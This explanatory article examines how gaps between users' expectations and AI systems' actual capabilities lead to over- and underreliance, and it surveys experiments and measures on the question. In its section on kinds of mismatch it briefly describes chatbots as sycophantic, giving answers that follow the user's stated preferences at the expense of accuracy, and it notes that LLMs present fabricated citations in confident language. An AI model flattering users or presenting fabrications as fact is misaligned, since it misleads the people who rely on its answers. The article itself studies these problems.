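# Mismatches between user expectations and actual AI capabilities as a safety hazard

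## What is an expectation mismatch, and when is it dangerous?

An expectation mismatch is a difference between what a person believes an automated system will do and what it does. People use such beliefs to decide which jobs to give a machine and which of its results to check, so a wrong belief can let through an error they would otherwise have caught. Engineers and psychologists studied the problem in cockpits, on ships and in paper mills long before chatbots existed. Large language models (LLMs), the text-producing AI models behind chatbots, have brought the problem to the general public, because anyone can ask them almost anything and their weaknesses often differ from a person's.

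In early 2026, a trivial example spread online. A user tells a chatbot that they want to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Wunderlich put the question to 53 models in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, and most of them chose walking, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model's reasoning, quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, was that starting the car and finding a spot would take longer than the walk. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that test. But by then leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A person who can solve olympiad problems can almost certainly answer the car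 wash question, so anyone who had watched a model solve one would have expected it to do the same.

Nobody comes to harm this way, because the advice is obviously silly and anyone who follows it discovers the mistake within 50 metres. In contrast, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes lawyers who filed a court brief with six LLM-generated citations to cases that did not exist. The lawyers did not know the citations were invented, because an invented citation looks just like a real one.

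### Beliefs, trust and reliance

A mental model is a person's working picture of what a system does, how it behaves and where it fails. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) describes mental models in general as simplified representations that people use to process new information and make predictions. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) uses an older distinction between functional models, which cover how to use a system, and structural models, which cover how it works. A person can have a good functional model and a poor structural one. For example, someone may be very good at getting a chatbot to draft a letter but not know that it can compose a citation instead of looking one up.

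The most important thing for users to understand for safety is the capability boundary, the line between the tasks or conditions a system handles well and those it does not. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the simplest formal version of a user's belief about this boundary. It is a function *m* that assigns either "true" (trust the system) or "false" to every input *x*. A perfect *m* returns "true" on exactly those inputs where the system is right. Real users have only a rough version, based on limited experience.

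Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust and reliance often go together, but either can occur without the other. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adds that a person may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Trust questionnaires are therefore a poor guide to what people will do when the system is wrong.

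Overreliance means relying on a system when it is wrong or worse than the alternative. Underreliance means rejecting it or not using it when it is right or better. In older literature, the terms for these are misuse and disuse. Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

Definitions of overreliance differ on its cause. Ibrahim and colleagues treat it as agreed that overreliance "emerges from misaligned trust or expectations". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) allows that it may also come from user error, or from a wish to avoid responsibility for a decision. If overreliance comes from wrong expectations by definition, no accident could count as evidence against the view that wrong expectations cause accidents. It is better to define overreliance by the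 behaviour alone and use evidence to determine its cause.

*AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses "mismatch" in another sense, for the gap between the performance a model can realistically reach and the performance a task requires. That gap can exist even when every user knows about it, so it is not a mismatch of expectations.

### From belief to harm

Lee and See borrow from social psychology the idea that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a simulation study, divides the last step into three choices a user has: solve the task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and verify its answer. Verifying takes effort, and a user who expects the answer to be right has little reason to do it.

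Put together, the path to an accident runs like this:

1. A person believes that the system can handle the task at hand.
2. Because of that belief, the person accepts the output without checking.
3. The output is wrong, and nobody notices.
4. Someone acts on it, and the action does damage.

In the legal brief example, a lawyer who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine for case law sees no need to look up the citations, and files a brief with invented ones. A second lawyer with the same wrong belief looks up every citation out of habit and files a clean brief, so the belief alone isn't enough to cause harm. A third knows that chatbots invent cases but has only an hour until the deadline and files the same bad brief as the first, so harm doesn't prove that the user held a wrong belief.

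Most mismatches never reach the fourth step. A mismatch becomes dangerous only when the stakes are high, the error is hard to see, there is little time to recover, and nobody else is checking. Saxena and colleagues observe that a moderately accurate transcript is good enough for a voicemail, where the listener can guess the odd wrong word, but inadequate for a court case. Errors by LLMs are hard to see because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, LLMs present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else. The lack of time to recover is one reason for concern about AI agents, systems that take actions themselves instead of producing text for a person to read. Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), in *Overreliance on AI*, remark that calls for human oversight make users "the last line of defense against AI failures", so if the user has misjudged the system, nobody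 else is there to catch the error.

One of these conditions can make up for the absence of another. In one of Lee and See's examples, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The crew had plenty of time to recover but could not use it, because they did not know that their automated navigation system had malfunctioned.

### Four kinds of mismatch

In the most familiar mismatch, the system can do less than its user believes. This leads to overreliance. The invented citations are a clear example, if the lawyers did believe the chatbot was a reliable source.

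Users may also underestimate what a system can do, which typically leads to underreliance. Lee and See cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Such losses attract less attention than crashes because no one investigates an accident that a rejected system would have prevented. They can be just as serious, as when a doctor harms a patient by dismissing a correct warning.

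Sometimes the system is doing something different from what the user expects, rather than more or less of it. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to assess a business plan may mistake agreement for an assessment, because LLMs tend to be sycophantic, meaning that their answers follow the user's stated preferences at the expense of accuracy. Aviation researchers use the term "automation surprise" for the moment when an operator discovers that the automation is not doing what they expected. A system can be very unlike a person without causing this surprise. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) points out that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and incapable of language, yet people rely on calculators without hesitation because they behave as expected.

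Finally, a user's correct belief about a system can become wrong when the system's limits change. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital after discharge. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. Her decisions about those patients may get worse even though the system has improved.

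In one experiment, paid online workers played a game in which they labeled objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Players could instead have the right answer computed, but they earned nothing for it. Accepting all the advice also earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so the only way to make money was to learn where the AI erred, for example on objects that were both blue and square. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. When the update removed some of the old errors without adding new ones, players earned more. When it introduced new errors, players did worse than those who had kept the old, less accurate version, because they had to relearn where the AI erred.

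Ordinary retraining can move the boundary a long way. In the same study, a simple statistical model for predicting deaths in hospital became clearly better overall when trained on 5,000 examples instead of 200, yet it got right only 40% of the cases that its predecessor had got right. That figure does not carry over to chatbots, since these were small classifiers from 2019, but a chatbot can also improve on average while making new errors in cases that users have learned to stop checking.

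### Other explanations for the same accidents

Ibrahim and colleagues group the influences on reliance under three judgements: how likely the system is to be right, how likely the person is to be right without it, and what is at stake either way. An expectation mismatch is an error in the first judgement. Someone can judge the system's reliability correctly and still rely on a bad output for any of the other reasons in this table, so an accident in which someone followed a wrong output is not by itself evidence of a mismatch.

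| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Wrong belief about the system | The person's stated expectations are wrong for the very cases where they err; correcting the belief reduces errors while time, effort and pay stay the same |
| Inattention | The person can state the system's limit when asked, but was not watching; a prompt to look restores performance |
| Workload or time pressure | Errors fall when the person has more time or fewer tasks, with no new information about the system |
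| Incentives and effort | Errors fall when checking becomes cheaper or mistakes become more costly to the person |
| Inability to do the task unaided | The person cannot tell a right output from a wrong one even when checking carefully; people with more skill catch the error |

Several of these have support. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked annotations suggested by an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, and when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. The first result supports the effort account. The second is at least consistent with the belief account, though an attitude is not the same as a specific belief about where a system fails. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports earlier work that also points to effort. In that work, explanations of an AI's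 advice stopped people from accepting wrong suggestions only if the explanations made checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting.

The evidence on inability is less clear. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites several studies that link harder tasks with stronger overreliance, as one would expect if people rely on a system when they can't do the task alone. However, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites a study in which more complex tasks reduced reliance on generative AI. These findings may not conflict, since people can rely on AI less overall without relying less on its wrong answers.

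*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) isolates the effect of belief by holding the underlying model fixed and varying how its capabilities are presented. In the game with the updated AI, the system changed instead, and some players' expectations lagged behind. The correct labels were random, so nobody could learn to do the labelling, and every player had the same pay and the same option to compute the answer. The players whose AI acquired new errors did worse because their mental model of it was out of date. This is good evidence that a wrong mental model can cause losses by itself, but it doesn't show how often that happens outside a game.

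There is also evidence that users' expectations can change without their behaviour changing. The experiment in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* varied whether an AI tool made errors on easy or hard tasks. This affected how well participants expected the tool to perform, but had no significant effect on how much they relied on it. An exploratory analysis found an effect on reliance among people who rarely consume AI-related content, who may have had weaker expectations to begin with. For everyone else, expectations and reliance seem less closely linked than the first two steps of the chain imply.

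Much of the research measures too little to settle the matter. Raees and Papangelis stress that counting how often people agree with an AI does not show whether its advice influenced them, since they may have reached the same answer alone. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording each person's own answer before showing them the AI's. Of the 729 search results that Raees and Papangelis screened, only 22 studies met their criteria, which included an objective measure of whether reliance was appropriate. Twenty of those 22 used novices. Accident investigators face a harder problem, since they usually have to reconstruct what someone believed after that person has learned the outcome.

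### How the International AI Safety Report classes the risk

The *International AI Safety Report* surveys the science on general-purpose AI. It was set up after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The second edition, which appeared in February 2026, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misunderstood capabilities have no separate heading, but Bengio and colleagues discuss them in two places.

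Their section on reliability, under malfunctions, covers systems that fabricate information, write flawed code or give misleading medical advice. They say such failures raise different concerns from human mistakes partly because users tend to trust confident-sounding outputs uncritically, and they warn that AI agents leave people fewer chances to step in. One challenge they list for policymakers is ensuring that users, as well as developers and deployers, have accurate information about how agents perform. They discuss automation bias under systemic risks, in a section on human autonomy that also covers the loss of skills and emotional dependence on chatbots.

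The split is understandable, but it puts the system's error and the user's readiness to accept it under different classes of risk, when an accident of the kind described above needs both. It also affects how we see the remedies. Bengio and colleagues list helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance as one possible mitigation for automation bias. That should work to the extent that wrong expectations are the cause. But the 2,784-person experiment they describe in the same passage suggests that the effort of correcting a mistake also matters, and better information doesn't reduce that effort.

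## How can the gap be measured, and what does it cost?

A wrong belief about an AI system causes a loss only if it changes what the user does. A simple model shows when this happens and how large the loss is.

A user's work can be divided into types of task. For each type, let *f* be how often it comes up, *c* the cost of an error, *a* the AI's accuracy, *h* the user's own accuracy, and *b* the accuracy the user believes the AI has. The user delegates a type of task when *b* is greater than *h*. Someone who knew the AI's true accuracy would delegate when *a* is greater than *h*. The cost of the mismatch is the sum of *f* × *c* × |*a* − *h*| over the types of task where these two rules lead to different choices.

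Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a user has 100 tasks, 80 routine and 20 unusual, and that each error counts as a loss of 1. The AI gets 95% of the routine tasks right but only 40% of the unusual ones. The user working alone gets 85% of each kind right.

| What the user does | Routine tasks right | Unusual tasks right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates everything | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| Does everything alone | 68 | 17 | 85 |
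| Delegates only the routine tasks | 76 | 17 | 93 |

The AI and the user are about equally good overall, but together they can do much better than either alone. A user who believes the AI is 95% accurate on everything will delegate all 100 tasks and get 9 fewer right than they could have (20 × 0.45). A user who believes it is 70% accurate on everything will delegate nothing and get 8 fewer right (80 × 0.10).

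A user can't locate the AI's capability boundary from its average accuracy. Suppose the developer publishes that average, 84%, and the user applies it to every task. They will do everything alone, because 84% is less than their own 85%. They lose the same 8 tasks as the user who thought the AI was 70% accurate, even though their figure is correct. If the AI were 98% accurate on routine tasks, its average would be about 86%, and the same user would delegate everything, including the unusual tasks that it mostly gets wrong.

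The size of the error in a belief is also a poor guide to the harm it causes. Someone who thinks the AI is 80% accurate on unusual tasks is wrong by 40 percentage points but loses nothing, because they still do those tasks themselves. Someone who thinks it is 90% accurate is wrong by 50 points and loses all 9. A survey showing that people greatly overestimate an AI system therefore doesn't show how much harm results. The harm also depends on the stakes. If errors on unusual tasks are five times as harmful, the loss from overestimating the AI rises to 45, while the loss from underestimating it stays at 8.

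The model leaves out the option of using the AI and checking its answer. It also assumes that users know their own accuracy. A user who wrongly believes they are 97% accurate will do the routine tasks alone, with worse results, even if they know exactly how good the AI is.

### Learning where the errors are

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "error boundary" for a function that maps each input to whether the AI's output is right. How easily users can find this boundary depends partly on its shape, and the paper focuses on two of its properties.

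Parsimony is how simple the boundary is to describe. An AI that errs on older patients with high blood pressure has a fairly simple boundary. If it also errs on younger patients with low blood pressure, the boundary is more complex.

Stochasticity is how unreliably a description of when the AI fails separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If an AI is wrong for every young patient with low blood pressure and right for everyone else, its error boundary is not stochastic. If it is right for 10% of those patients, the boundary is slightly stochastic. Stochasticity can arise because the AI and the user see different information. Two patients may look the same to a doctor but differ in the data the AI uses, and then the doctor can't tell why the AI got one right and the other wrong.

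Bansal and colleagues tested both properties in the same object-labelling game they used for their experiment on updates, with 25 workers in each condition. Players generally learned where the AI erred, but it took a while. One worker, whose AI was wrong about every small circle, first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. The worker made most of their mistakes before about round 45, when they began to see that colour didn't matter.

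Players earned more when a single rule described the AI's errors than when it took two. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.

Stochasticity affected how many workers made the best choice. In conditions where the AI was always right outside the error pattern and wrong 70%, 85% or 100% of the time inside it, the share of workers making the best choice rose over time to 100%. In another condition, the AI was wrong 85% of the time inside the pattern and 15% of the time outside it, and the share stayed close to 50%.

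Part of this difference may come from the payoffs. Wrong advice again cost four times what right advice earned, so accepting made sense only when the AI was more than 80% likely to be right. When all the errors fell inside the pattern, accepting advice outside it earned 4 cents every time. When 15% of the advice outside it was wrong, accepting it earned only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so workers had much less to gain from learning the pattern. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, which probably makes learning look easier than it is.

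Still, the result is discouraging for people who use chatbots. An LLM can make mistakes on almost any kind of task, so using one is probably closer to the condition in which players barely improved. A question to a chatbot also has far more features than a coloured shape.

These results mean that two equally accurate AI systems can lead to different outcomes when people use them. Bansal and colleagues advise developers to choose the model with more predictable errors when accuracy is similar, and they think a slightly less accurate model can sometimes be the better choice. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reaches a similar view from a study using a combat game. The researchers planted faults in the AI players, one of which stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the user had an odd number of Marines. Participants who understood the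 faults were better at choosing when to use the AI, and could also move their own units to draw enemies out of the bad quadrant so that the AI would work. The decision model above leaves out this benefit because it treats the AI's accuracy as fixed.

### The main measures

Outside such games, researchers rarely know the AI's accuracy, the user's accuracy and the user's belief for every type of task, so they usually measure one or more of the following.

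- **Acceptance of wrong advice** is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people adopt. It is the usual measure of overreliance.
- **Rejection of right advice** is the share of the AI's right answers that people don't adopt. It is the usual measure of underreliance.
- **Human-AI team accuracy** is the share of final decisions that are right.
- **The calibration gap** is the difference between how well people's confidence in an AI's answers matches its actual accuracy and how well the AI's own confidence does.
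- **The discrimination gap** is the difference between how well people can tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones and how well the AI's own confidence does so.

The two gaps come from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). An LLM's "own confidence" here is the internal probability it assigns to its answer, and users normally don't see that probability.

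For calibration, Steyvers and colleagues use a score called expected calibration error. They sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average those differences, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m* and *N* is the total number of answers. A score of 0 is perfect.

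They measure discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. In their experiments, which used models from 2024 and earlier, people scored about 0.59 to 0.60 and the models 0.75 to 0.78.

For three users from the illustration, the next table gives the calibration error and AUC of each user's own beliefs. The AUC counts ties as half.

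| | Knows the boundary (95% and 40%) | Believes 95% on everything | Knows only the average (84%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks right | 93 | 84 | 85 |
| AI's wrong answers accepted, out of 16 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| AI's right answers not used, out of 84 | 8 | 0 | 84 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The user who knows only the average accepts no wrong answers and has no calibration error, but gets 8 fewer tasks right than the user who knows the boundary.

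### Accepting and rejecting advice

Anything that makes people more suspicious of an AI in general tends to make them accept less wrong advice but also reject more correct advice. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) found that when an AI acted as a devil's advocate instead of recommending an answer, overreliance fell and underreliance rose, whether the AI was performing well or badly. A study that reports only the drop in overreliance will make the intervention look better than it is. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance.

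When researchers have recorded people's own answers first, they can look only at the cases where the AI's advice could have made a difference. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced a pair of measures for this. In the version that *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses, they are:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
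- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

People's willingness to switch to right advice and their tendency to keep their own right answers can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch to right advice than explanations that only listed important features. But people who saw examples were less likely to keep their own right answers than people who saw no explanation. Both effect sizes are very uncertain, with intervals of about 0% to 33% for the first and 1% to 25% for the second.

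A single score that combines following right advice with overriding wrong advice can rise even when people get no better at overriding wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised a score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a significant difference. A combined score can rise like this if people just follow the AI more often. If an AI is right on 80 of 100 tasks, and some change makes people 5 percentage points more likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong, they follow 4 more right answers and 1 more wrong one. The score goes up by 3 points, although they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

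The standard for judging reliance can also count good decisions as failures. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition of appropriate reliance, which is agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. By this definition, the user who knows the boundary in the table fails on 12 tasks, accepting 4 wrong answers on routine tasks and passing up 8 right answers on unusual ones. But the user couldn't have known which tasks these were, and delegating the routine tasks was still the best decision.

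Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition can lead to contradictions. When a person with AI advice does worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. Yet in several experiments, most of the lost performance came from people accepting wrong advice, which suggests they relied on it too much.

Their solution is to compare people with an imaginary, perfectly rational decision-maker who has the same information, and to measure the difference in payoff instead of counting mistakes. They divide this difference into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

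Guo and colleagues count only cases where the person and the AI disagree, but the 100 tasks still illustrate the idea. Suppose a user delegates 80 tasks, the right number, but includes all 20 unusual ones and keeps 20 routine ones. They get 82 right (57 + 8 + 17), which is worse than delegating everything or nothing. They have no reliance loss and a discrimination loss of 11 tasks.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with advice from an AI. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. The main analysis probably exaggerates this loss, because it compares people with an imaginary decision-maker who in effect knows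 how each question turned out, but the conclusions held in a coarser analysis that avoids this problem. If the conclusions are right, people needed to know which questions the AI was likely to get wrong, and telling them to trust it less would have helped little.

### Team accuracy

Team accuracy is the measure closest to what most people care about, and Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of their 22 studies measured some form of decision accuracy. But team accuracy can stay the same even when users have learned exactly what researchers wanted to teach them.

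Suppose the user in the illustration gets 40% of the unusual tasks right, the same as the AI. Delegating everything still gives 84 right answers, and so does learning where the boundary lies and doing the unusual tasks alone. Knowing when the AI will probably fail doesn't raise the total because the user has no better alternative.

Steyvers and colleagues saw this on multiple-choice questions, where wording that matched the model's confidence helped people judge its answers but did not make their own answers more accurate. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, therefore propose measuring whether users can predict when an LLM will fail. That ability may be useless in an experiment where people must answer alone, but elsewhere they could ask a colleague or look the answer up. If the user in the illustration can pass the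 20 unusual tasks to someone who gets 85% of them right, the total goes back up to 93.

Predicting failures is also not enough if users don't act on their predictions, as with the lawyer who knew that chatbots invent cases but had only an hour left. A study that measures predictions, behaviour and accuracy together can show which step went wrong.

Team accuracy can also be high when people don't know the AI's limits. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it was almost the best possible strategy. People in such a study can improve simply by doing what the AI recommends, so the results are very little evidence of whether they know its limits.

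### Confidence and trust

Calibration and discrimination measure beliefs more directly, but neither is sufficient alone. The user who believes the AI is 84% accurate on every task has perfect calibration but no ability to discriminate. Another user, who believes the AI is 80% accurate on routine tasks and 20% accurate on unusual ones, ranks the tasks correctly and has the same AUC, 0.83, as the user who knows the boundary. But because 80% is below their own accuracy of 85%, they delegate nothing and lose 8 tasks.

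The same calibration error can also come from people who trust an AI too much, people who trust it too little, or a mixture. The calibration gap compares users' confidence with the model's own, which works only if the model's confidence is accurate. If a model is badly overconfident, its users can be just as overconfident without any gap appearing. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that scores like expected calibration error, which researchers designed for systems that sort inputs into categories, miss many of the ways an LLM's confidence can be wrong. This is especially true for AI agents, which repeatedly have to decide whether to act, check their work or ask for help.

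Questionnaires are the cheapest way to find out what people think of a system, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis included some subjective measure. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who reported relying more on an AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (*r* = 0.425), so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A general question about trust also can't show whether someone knows which tasks the AI is bad at.

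### Chatbots

Most of these measures need a clear piece of advice and a right answer to compare it with. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that conversations with chatbots often have neither. A user might accept an LLM's argument but reject its recommendation, and it is unclear whether that counts as reliance. In a long exchange, the LLM may also influence how the user thinks about the problem without giving any advice to accept or reject.

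Researchers have some partial solutions. When the answer is a number, they can measure how far people move their own estimate towards the AI's, a measure called the weight of advice. For writing and coding, they can count how many of the AI's suggestions, or even words, a user keeps. For factual questions, they can record whether users click on the sources.

Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest judging reliance by its outcome, so that a user overrelies if they rely on an LLM and don't achieve what they wanted. Like the common definition of appropriate reliance, this one wrongly counts bad luck as a mistake. The user who knows the boundary would be overrelying on the AI in the 4 routine tasks it happened to get wrong. But advice about a career or a relationship can't be checked against a list of correct answers, so the user's outcome may be the best evidence available.

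## How do people come to believe an AI system can do something?

People see an AI system do a few things, or hear what others say about it, and guess what else it can do. They often guess as they would about a person, and everyday use doesn't always show them when they have guessed wrong.

### Guessing from a few answers

After seeing a model answer one question, people guess whether it can answer others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalization function. They write it as *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*), which is how likely a person thinks model *f* is to answer question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to question *x′*.

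To measure how seeing one LLM answer changes people's expectations about another, one study asked online participants how likely an LLM was to get a certain question right. The participants then saw how the LLM had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey didn't name the LLM. It used 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two standard test sets, with subjects including law, literature and reasoning puzzles, and collected 18,972 before-and-after judgements.

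For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. They learn nothing about an LLM's arithmetic from seeing it answer a question about a sitcom correctly. The researchers therefore focused later rounds of the survey on pairs that seemed likely to change people's estimates.

People's beliefs about what an LLM could do changed in fairly predictable ways when they saw it answer a question. BERT, a small language model from 2018, was trained to predict from the text of two questions whether seeing the LLM's answer to one would change people's belief about whether it could answer the other. On 492 new pairs, BERT had an AUC of 0.81, where guessing would give 0.5. A baseline that used only whether the LLM had answered the first question correctly scored 0.60, and GPT-4, given ten examples, scored 0.64. A developer could in principle use a predictor like this to find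 out in advance where users will overestimate a model.

Wrong answers changed people's beliefs more often than right ones did. For random pairs of questions, the trained predictor estimated a 46% chance that a wrong answer to one question would change someone's belief about the other, and a 32% chance that a right answer would.

### When a better model gets worse results

People's guesses about what an AI system can do matter because people use them to choose what to ask. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people usually learn first. A user who realises that the first model can only do arithmetic will give it only arithmetic, and it will always be right. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable problems may decide that it can do all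 three kinds of maths. If the user then asks each kind equally often, the model will be wrong a third of the time.

The second model is at least as good as the first on every question, but its user gets more wrong answers. That user also gets their multivariable calculus done, so whether they are worse off depends on how much harm the mistakes do.

To see how real models fare, the researchers used their predictor to estimate what people would believe about eight LLMs, and compared this with the LLMs' actual answers. A right answer scores *b*, the believed chance that it would be right, and a wrong answer scores 1 − *b*. Wrong answers count α times as much as right ones. A user who cares that much about mistakes should delegate a question only if *b* is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 99 corresponds to someone who wants to be 99% sure. These are the scores for four of the eight models, where higher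 is better:

| Confidence the user requires | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at 50% and 90%, but lowest at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to ask them.

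The calculus example proves that this can happen, but the scores are weak evidence that it does. The researchers divide each score by the total weight of the model's right and wrong answers, so making fewer mistakes doesn't improve a model's score. When someone wants to be 99% sure before delegating a question, nearly all the weight is on wrong answers, and the score is roughly how much people doubted those answers. GPT-4's 0.379 means that people would on average have given those answers a bit over a 60% chance of being right, which is too low for that person to delegate anyway. Alpaca's score is almost the same. So people seem to be very slightly worse at foreseeing any given GPT-4 error, but GPT-4 also makes fewer errors.

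The study also covers only beliefs. It modelled the decision to use an LLM but did not observe anyone making it. All eight LLMs in the study are now old.

### Hard tasks and easy tasks

In a person, skill at a hard task is good evidence of skill at an easier one of the same kind. An economist who can work out a savings rate can presumably add and multiply, because students learn arithmetic before economics and need it for the calculations. People seem to apply the same logic to LLMs. In one of Vafa and colleagues' examples, a model of how people's beliefs change predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would have little effect on whether people thought the LLM could answer a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would make them doubt it could. The researchers warn that this pattern doesn't always hold.

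Success at an advanced task is unreliable evidence that an LLM can do a simpler one, because LLMs learn from a huge body of text without having to master simple skills before they can imitate advanced ones. Llama-2 (70B) correctly answered a question about income and saving, which made people more confident that it could do a plain arithmetic problem, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also tracked which positions some football players had swapped into, then failed on a nearly identical problem. Researchers call this uneven pattern of abilities the "jagged frontier", and the car wash question is another example of it.

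If people expect an AI to find easy tasks easy, they might be especially reluctant to use one that fails at them. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, published in April 2026, tested this with 577 US adults. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, the simplest of which had three boxes in a row. The tool failed on one, three or five of either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use it on new diagrams, where each success paid 50 cents.

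People bid less when the tool had made more errors, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made little difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy ones and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

People also reacted surprisingly little to the number of errors. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen should have been willing to pay up to 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. Actual bids dropped by 6 cents. Participants had to write their own prompts, which would explain low bids in general but only part of the difference between these two drops.

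The effect on beliefs was also small. Easy-task errors reduced people's agreement with statements like "Using AI increases my productivity" slightly more than hard-task errors did, but these are opinions about AI in general. The main comparison also averages each person's bids over all the new diagrams. If someone noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams, and so bid less for those and more for complex ones, the average might not show it. The result is therefore good evidence that easy-task errors didn't put people off the tool as a whole, but it provides little evidence about whether they learned where it fails.

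### What people hear about AI

People also form beliefs about AI from what others tell them. A product's name can suggest abilities the product doesn't have, as critics say of Tesla's Autopilot. People are often told that LLMs are companions.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested the effect of that message. In November 2024, 470 people watched either no video or one of three short videos, which presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

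People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities (5.00 vs. 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 vs. 1.62), but their ratings of physical capacities hardly differed. The effect on mental capacities appeared again in August 2025 with 604 new participants.

Believing that LLMs have minds didn't make people trust them more. People who watched a video presenting LLMs as companions reported less trust in LLM output than those who watched one presenting them as tools (4.31 against 4.77 out of 7).

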